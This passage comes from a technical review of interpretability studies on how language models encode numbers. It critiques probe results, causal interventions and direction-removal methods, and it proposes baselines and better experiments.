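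Yuchi and colleagues appear to have given both numbers in a pair the same number of digits before converting one of them. If so, a probe at the second number could also get that number's order of magnitude from the first.

All the exponents in this dataset are positive, so a larger final token always means a larger number. Negative exponents would break this link, since $10^{-8}$ is smaller than $10^{-2}$. Another option would be to write the same value with different exponents, such as 570 as "57 × 10^1", "5.7 × 10^2" and "0.57 × 10^3". A probe that recovered the magnitude would give all three the same estimate, while one that depended on the exponent would give estimates that differ by factors of ten.

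### Numbers in scientific papers

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes on 4,000 numbers from scientific papers, running the complete papers through the models. They kept only numbers with a decimal point or in scientific notation. In one respect, the papers are a better test than the synthetic questions, because the length of such numbers is a poor guide to their size. For example, 0.375 has more characters than 37.5 but is a hundred times smaller.

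On 500 other samples from the papers, Mistral 7B's probe had an $R^2$ of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19.06%. Half of the estimates were therefore within about 19% of the true value, but given the $R^2$, others must have been off by large factors. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play different roles in papers and that the model may represent them in different subspaces, in which case a single linear probe can't recover them all.

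The 19% error is hard to judge without a baseline. If the numbers were evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, always predicting 0.75 would give a median error of about 18%. The actual numbers must vary more than that, but proportions, probabilities and accuracies are common in papers, so a well-chosen constant might still have a fairly low error. The $R^2$ of 0.51 shows that the probe recovers a good deal more than a constant. But values such as 0.05 presumably occur in both the training and the test samples, so it doesn't show whether the probe recovers size for numbers absent from its training sample.

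Opitz and Michail compared embeddings of number words and digits for quantities from zero to ten and one hundred. In all-mpnet-base-v2, "one" was clearly more similar to "1" than to any other number. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer model, "one" was also highly similar to "0", and "nine liters" was dissimilar to every quantity written in digits, including 9 liters. Similarity between whole vectors is not a probe result, but these examples show that a model doesn't necessarily place two spellings of a number close together.

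### A sum before it is written

A third approach is to probe for a quantity that no token in the text spells out, such as the answer to an addition problem before the model has written it. For the question about 123 and 456, this means probing for the sum, 579, at the question's last token.

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at that token to predict the base-2 logarithm of the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. The correlation and $R^2$ were high, as they were for the two input numbers, but at every layer fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the answer.

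The probe can't copy the digits of the answer from the input, but it can estimate the answer's size from the numbers in the question. Both always have the same number of digits. Two three-digit numbers add up to something between 200 and 1,998, and sums near the middle of that range are the most common. Assuming evenly spread numbers and correct answers, one can work out how well different predictors would do on lengths of two to ten digits:

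| What the predictor knows | $R^2$ for the logarithm of the sum | Median relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the two numbers | 0.996 | 29% |
| Length and both first digits | 0.9999 | 2.7% |

The length predicts the sum even better than it predicts either input number, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 for the sum. Zhu and colleagues found that the input numbers remain readable at later positions, so the probe may be combining information about them from the activation. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model has already added the numbers.

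Subtraction is a harder test. The difference between two four-digit numbers can be 5 or 5,000, so their length predicts it less well, and the same calculation gives an $R^2$ of about 0.97. Zhu and colleagues also ran this experiment and report similar trends. The best check would use problems that the model gets wrong. A probe that follows the wrong answer rather than the true sum has found something that the model computed. These models' accuracy on addition drops sharply at six digits, which would provide plenty of wrong answers. But a probe for the logarithm could not reliably distinguish 579 from 589, so this check requires digit probes such as those in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, which recovered the answers that a model went on to give.

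### Birth years and populations

A model can output Karl Popper's birth year, 1902, even though his name contains no digits. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) chose 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six numeric properties and asked a model for each one's value, such as a person's birth year or a town's population. They then used the activation at the last token of the name to predict the number in the model's answer.

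They used partial least squares, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did for numerals. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions in the activation predicted the birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for the other properties except elevation, where it was 0.43. Two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the names or replaced the activations with random vectors, they found no predictive directions.

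The input in this design contains no number, so the score can't come from the number of digits, the first digit or token identity, the explanations that cause the most trouble elsewhere. The activation must therefore contain information from which a linear probe can estimate the year.

But a probe could use other shortcuts. A name can indicate a nationality and an era, and a model that can identify Popper also encodes that he was a twentieth-century philosopher. A probe could give each of these categories a contribution based on its typical birth year and add them up, as a value probe can do with digits. For latitude and longitude, the country would often be enough for a good estimate. Shuffling the answers among all names also breaks their link to these categories, so the control doesn't test for these shortcuts. Shuffling birth years only among people from the same country and century would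 test for them.

The score also allows large errors: if the birth years were evenly spread from 1800 to 1999, an $R^2$ of 0.91 would mean a typical error of 17 years. Knowing only the decade would give an $R^2$ of 0.998. The probe thus recovers roughly when someone lived, which could come from a scale on which 1902 lies between 1901 and 1903, from the leading digits of an answer the model is preparing, or from categories. Testing whether the probe can correctly order people born in the same decade would be more informative.

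### Counting characters

The strongest example of a magnitude without a numeral comes from predicting line breaks. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to work out when each line is full. The tokens don't show how many characters they contain, so the model has to learn their lengths and add them up. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, keeps this count. They recorded the model's activations on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

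A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If each line width contributes the same amount of text, that corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters. A probe that chose among 150 classes, one for each count, had a typical error of 5 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. The linear probe works because the count increases steadily along one direction. By the standards of most number probing, the probe's success would establish a linear encoding, even though the curve also bends through other directions. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. The stretches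 get wider as the count rises, which resembles the compression that other studies found for numerals.

The researchers also explain that a straight line would serve the model badly, because keeping 150 positions far enough apart to resist noise would require very long vectors for the highest counts. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors have similar lengths. It also lets the model compare the count with the line width by rotating one onto the other, which is impossible in one dimension. The curve affects the model's predictions about whether to break the line, which changed when the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count.

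A probe for character count might instead be reading the number of tokens since the line break, since longer lines usually have more tokens. If tokens average 5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, the token count alone would give an $R^2$ of about 0.95 on this dataset. The probe's score of 0.985 is higher, and the researchers also traced how the model adds up token lengths, so the probe seems to have found a character count.

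The evidence is weaker for open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment on text with lines of 150 characters, with these scores at the best layer:

| Model | $R^2$ for the character count |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 |

The average activations again form smooth curves in the better models. But with the same assumptions about token length, a token count would give an $R^2$ of about 0.95 here too, so none of these scores requires the model to count characters. Because every line has 150 characters, a probe also can't distinguish the number of characters so far from the number remaining. For example, a position 40 characters into a line is always 110 characters from its end. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

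Their result shows that a language model can represent a quantity by its size, with neighbouring values close together, when there are no digits to copy. It does not show whether the model's representation of the numeral 42 has anything in common with its representation of a count of 42 characters. One could test this by training a probe on character counts and applying it, without retraining, to the activations at numerals. If the probe put 41, 42 and 43 in order, neither the spelling of the numerals nor their tokens could explain it, because the probe's training would not have involved those numerals.

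## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the information it recovers affects the model's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output is the value of the second unit. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, which looks like an intermediate step in the addition. But that unit has an output weight of 0, so changing the 7 to 100 would leave the output at 9.

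In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties from trained networks with high accuracy even when the network's task didn't require them.

An intervention can show whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The researcher changes an activation at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

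### What the two accounts predict

Suppose a model answers "375 + 0 =" with 375, and a researcher changes its activation for the first number.

| Change to the activation | If the model uses a magnitude coordinate | If it uses a digit code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short push along a value probe's direction | Slightly larger answer, such as 380 | 375 |
| Long push along the same direction | Much larger answer | A jump in one digit, such as 975 |
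| Replace only the tens digit, 7 with 2 | No orderly change | 325 |

The magnitude and digit accounts both predict a larger answer after a long push along the probe's direction. In a one-hot digit code, the push strengthens a 9 in the hundreds place more than any other digit, so 375 turns into 975 if later layers use the strongest digit in each place. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher needs to know how much the answer changed.

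### Changing a sum

Zhu and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit, while it added four-digit numbers. They ran it on 5678 + 1234 and on 9999 + 1234, then repeated the first run with some activations at layer 8 replaced by those from the second:

| Digits replaced | Model's answer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6912 | |
| All four | 11233 | +4,321 |
| 5 | 10912 | +4,000 |
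| 6 | 7212 | +300 |
| 7 | 6932 | +20 |
| 8 | 6913 | +1 |

Replacing one digit's activation changed the sum by exactly what that digit contributes. In the last row, the new activation comes from the final 9 of 9999, where a value probe should give about 9999. If the model took the number's value from this position, its answer should have been close to 11233. It answered as if the number were 5679, so it doesn't seem to use the value that a probe recovers there to compute this sum.

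This supports the digit account, but Mistral's tokenizer makes the result more likely. The digits enter the model at four positions and can stay there until it uses them. In Llama 3 8B, 375 is a single token, so this method can't swap its digits. Zhu and colleagues also list these answers for only one question and one layer. They report that replacing the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than expected, which they can't explain.

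Before layer 14, replacing the activations at the numbers strongly affected the answer. After layer 20, replacing the activations at the prompt's last token affected it instead. Replacing activations at the other words had almost no effect, although probes recover the input numbers there too. Zhu and colleagues describe the values recovered at those words as "memorized" rather than "used".

Their second experiment changed the model's answer instead of its inputs. They added a vector of length 2 along the direction of their probe for the logarithm of the answer, at six consecutive layers and for every token the model generated. When they did this at layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer than its original one on 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than when they pushed along the activation's own direction. Pushing the opposite way to get smaller answers worked best at similar layers,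 so a tendency of disturbed models to give large numbers can't fully explain the result.

For 2936 + 3519, pushing the activations along the probe's direction at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer from 6455 to 12515, which has one more digit. The probe's direction may mostly encode the length of the answer, since length accounts for nearly all the variation in the probe's training targets. A push that only made answers longer would still count as a success. The share of answers that grew but still had four digits would be more informative.

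Zhu and colleagues also tried to shift the model's answer by a specific amount, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that moving the activation in a straight line takes it out of the region where the model can decode it.

### Reversing a digit

Levy and Geva tried to make Llama 3 8B output a specific number. They gave it questions of the form "375 + 0 =" and edited the number's activation at layer 3. Each of their circular probes uses two directions for one digit, and they reversed the activation's component along both. The opposite point on the circle is five digits away, so reversing the components for the tens digit of 375 should change the 7 to a 2 and give 325. They did this for every digit of every number from 0 to 999.

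| Edited digit | Exact result | Close result | Random number would be close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

"Close" apparently means off by at most one step in the edited digit, which allows an error of up to 100 for the hundreds digit but only 1 for the units digit. The last column, which is not from the study, is based on this reading and shows that 50% for the units digit is a much stronger result than 47% for the hundreds digit.

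A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, so the digit edits do far better than chance, which a magnitude coordinate alone wouldn't explain. Still, 85% to 90% of the edits missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may pass on some information before layer 3. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes how such redundancy can mislead researchers. If a network holds two copies of a property and uses only one, editing the other has no effect, so the network appears not to use the property.

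Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed component by 19. Write $p$ for the activation's component along the two directions. A plain reversal removes $p$ and adds $-p$, while theirs removes $p$ and adds $-19p$:

$$h - 2p \quad \text{against} \quad h - 20p.$$

The edit is thus ten times as large as a plain reversal. They reasoned that if the model held several copies, it would give more weight to an enlarged one, and they chose the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The edited activation must lie far outside the model's normal range. They don't report a control with equally large reversals along random directions, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the digit.

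The factor of 19 also makes the edit less useful for telling a circle from a one-hot code. In a one-hot code for the digit 7, a plain reversal lowers the entry for 7 from 1 to 0.6 and raises the entry for 2 from 0 to 0.4, so the entry for 7 is still the largest. With the factor, the entry for 7 becomes −3, the entry for 2 becomes 4, and the entries for 1 and 3 become 3.2. The enlarged edit should therefore work on a one-hot code too, and near misses such as 1 or 3 would be unsurprising.

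### Early and late layers

Cacioli tested whether magnitude affects comparisons in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. For 200 questions, he pushed activations along his magnitude probe's direction at four strengths and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. As a control, he also pushed activations along ten random directions.

His planned test asked the models to compare numbers written in digits, and it failed. The models were almost always right, so a push had little room to change the probabilities. He then ran an exploratory version with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger:

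| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest logarithmic geometry) | 1.1 points | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest logarithmic geometry) | 0.1 points | 2.29 |

(For Llama's layer 23, Cacioli gives 1.1 points in one place and 0.1 in another. Only 1.1 fits the ratio.)

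He concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones the models use for comparison. This fits Llama better than Mistral, where the effect at layer 22 was tiny but more than twice that of random directions. Timing could explain the difference between early and late layers. In Zhu and colleagues' additions, the activations at the numbers stopped mattering after layer 20, presumably because the model had already passed on the necessary information. The geometry in late layers could therefore be left over from an earlier step.

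Even the largest effect is small, since Llama got 78.6% of these questions right without any push. The direction is also uncertain, because it comes from Cacioli's overfitted probe. He notes that a failed push along one direction doesn't rule out a late layer using magnitude in another form.

### Why the success rates don't rank the codes

| Intervention | What counts | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
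| Zhu and colleagues, push on the answer | Any larger answer | 73% | Much lower for a push along the activation itself |
| Levy and Geva, reversed digit | Exactly the intended number | 10–15% | 0.1% for a random number |
| Levy and Geva, linear edit | Exactly the intended number | Under 1% | 0.1% for a random number |
| Cacioli, push at Llama's layer 5 | Change in probability | 2.8 points | 0.7 points for random directions |

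The gap between 73% and 15% does not show that models rely more on magnitude than on digits, because the two experiments define success differently. If the original answer is 6455, Zhu and colleagues would count both 6456 and 12515 as successes, while Levy and Geva accept only one number out of a thousand. The experiments also differ in the model, the number of layers edited, and whether the edit targets an answer or an input.

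Levy and Geva tested both edits on the same model and counted only exact matches. The circular digit edit succeeded 10–15% of the time, and the linear magnitude edit under 1%. They take this as evidence that the digit representation has more causal effect than magnitude. But an exact match is the wrong test for an approximate code. If a model relied only on a magnitude coordinate with the 2.3% median error of Yuchi and colleagues' probes, and the errors were normally distributed, an edit aimed at 375 would give exactly 375 only about 3% of the time. It is also unclear whether Levy and Geva enlarged the linear edit as they did the circular one.

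A fairer experiment would apply both edits in the same model, at the same layer and with the same target numbers, and report exact matches and median relative error for each. Changing 399 to 401 would be a good case because it barely changes the magnitude but changes all three digits.

### Swapping learned directions

Some newer experiments swap a few coordinates of the activations between two runs of a model. This keeps each coordinate within its normal range, unlike shifting the activations by a large amount.

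In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but swapping the coordinate along a single direction at layer 13 changed which number the model chose. One attention head then copies the first number's coordinate to the second number's position, and neurons in the next layers compare the two. The model computes the position of the larger number before identifying the number itself. When the researchers copied activations from a question about 60 and 10 into one about 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number in its own question.

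This is better evidence than Cacioli's pushes that the model uses magnitude. But the two numbers in a pair always had different tens digits, so a direction that represented only the tens digits, in order, would have been enough to produce the result. Testing pairs such as 41 and 48 would show whether the direction also reflects the units digits.

When quantities have units, the model may compare the numbers and the units separately. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base as it compared metric lengths. The most effective interventions changed two learned variables, the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the difference between the sizes of the units. Changing the two total lengths was less effective.

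Exact edits can also succeed much more often than Levy and Geva's did. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, swapped 22 learned directions in Gemma 4 12B just before it answered additions and subtractions with results below 100. The model then gave the intended number in 69% to 86% of cases. These rates aren't directly comparable with Levy and Geva's 10–15%, because Juan and colleagues trained the directions to make such swaps succeed and edited layer 43 of 48, close to the output.

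Juan and colleagues also tested whether these directions contained more than the next digit. Nine of them directly affect the model's choice of that digit. When the original and target numbers had the same first digit, swapping only the other 13 left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to the target's in 77.6% of cases. They conclude that the model forms an abstract number before writing it out. But because the two numbers differ only in their second digit, the model might just store that digit until it needs it.

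### Removing a direction

Researchers also remove information to see whether a model can do without it. The simplest method deletes the activation's component along the probe's direction, a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that deleting a probe's direction from a model's activations usually leaves the information there, so neither a large drop in the model's accuracy nor the lack of one proves whether the model needs that information. Jiang studied small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s. After deleting the direction, he trained a new probe on the remaining activations, and it was as accurate as the old one. In one network, the old probe's accuracy was 98.7% and the new probe's was 98.8%.

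Suppose an activation has two entries that both hold the value $y$, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first. Deleting what the probe uses leaves $(0, y)$. A network that uses the first entry then fails, although $y$ is still readable from the second. A network that uses the second entry is unaffected, although it still needs $y$.

Jiang instead removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%, so the networks did depend on information that had looked unused.

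The method can leave information in a form that no linear probe finds. In pretrained models with 768 entries per activation, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, and Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries per activation. Jiang also didn't test number probes.

Deleting a magnitude direction can leave a number's digits recoverable. Suppose the activations are one-hot digit codes for 0 to 999, and a researcher deletes the direction that a ridge probe finds for the value. By direct calculation, the best new linear probe for the value has an $R^2$ of 0, but a linear classifier can still identify all three digits of every number. Researchers should therefore refit digit probes as well as value probes after deleting a magnitude direction.

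### When a model's answer contradicts its activations

When Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, the models' stated answers were far less accurate than a probe's. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 8,000 such questions. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning that also rewarded the model for making the comparison readable by a linear probe.

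| Model | Probe | Stated answer | After fine-tuning | With probe training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
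| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The gap between the first two columns is large in every model, but the probe had an advantage because it was trained on 8,000 questions, while the models saw one worked example before giving their answers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in that example, and it switched when the researchers reversed the example. More examples helped all the models, and they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. So the models scored low partly because they misunderstood the task and partly because they failed to use the comparison that the probe reads.

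The layer at which information appears may also matter. Probes for the comparison became accurate only in later layers, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that information in earlier layers is more useful to the rest of the network. Across the seven models, the average accuracy of probes on the first three layers correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' stated answers.

For the last column, they added the probe's classification error to the usual training objective:

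$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}.$$

This raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 96.44% to 95.81%, but that is only 10 of the 1,600 test questions and could easily be chance, as could Llama 2's gain of two questions. The gains for Mistral and the two Qwen-based models are much too large to be chance.

Yuchi and colleagues take the average gain as evidence that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. But the added term also trains the model directly on which number is larger, so it could improve the answers without improving the representation of either number. They acknowledge that they didn't change activations while the model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show how the model uses those activations. They also tried adding the magnitude probe's error, but this didn't help. They say this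 is because the magnitudes were already very accurate on these questions.
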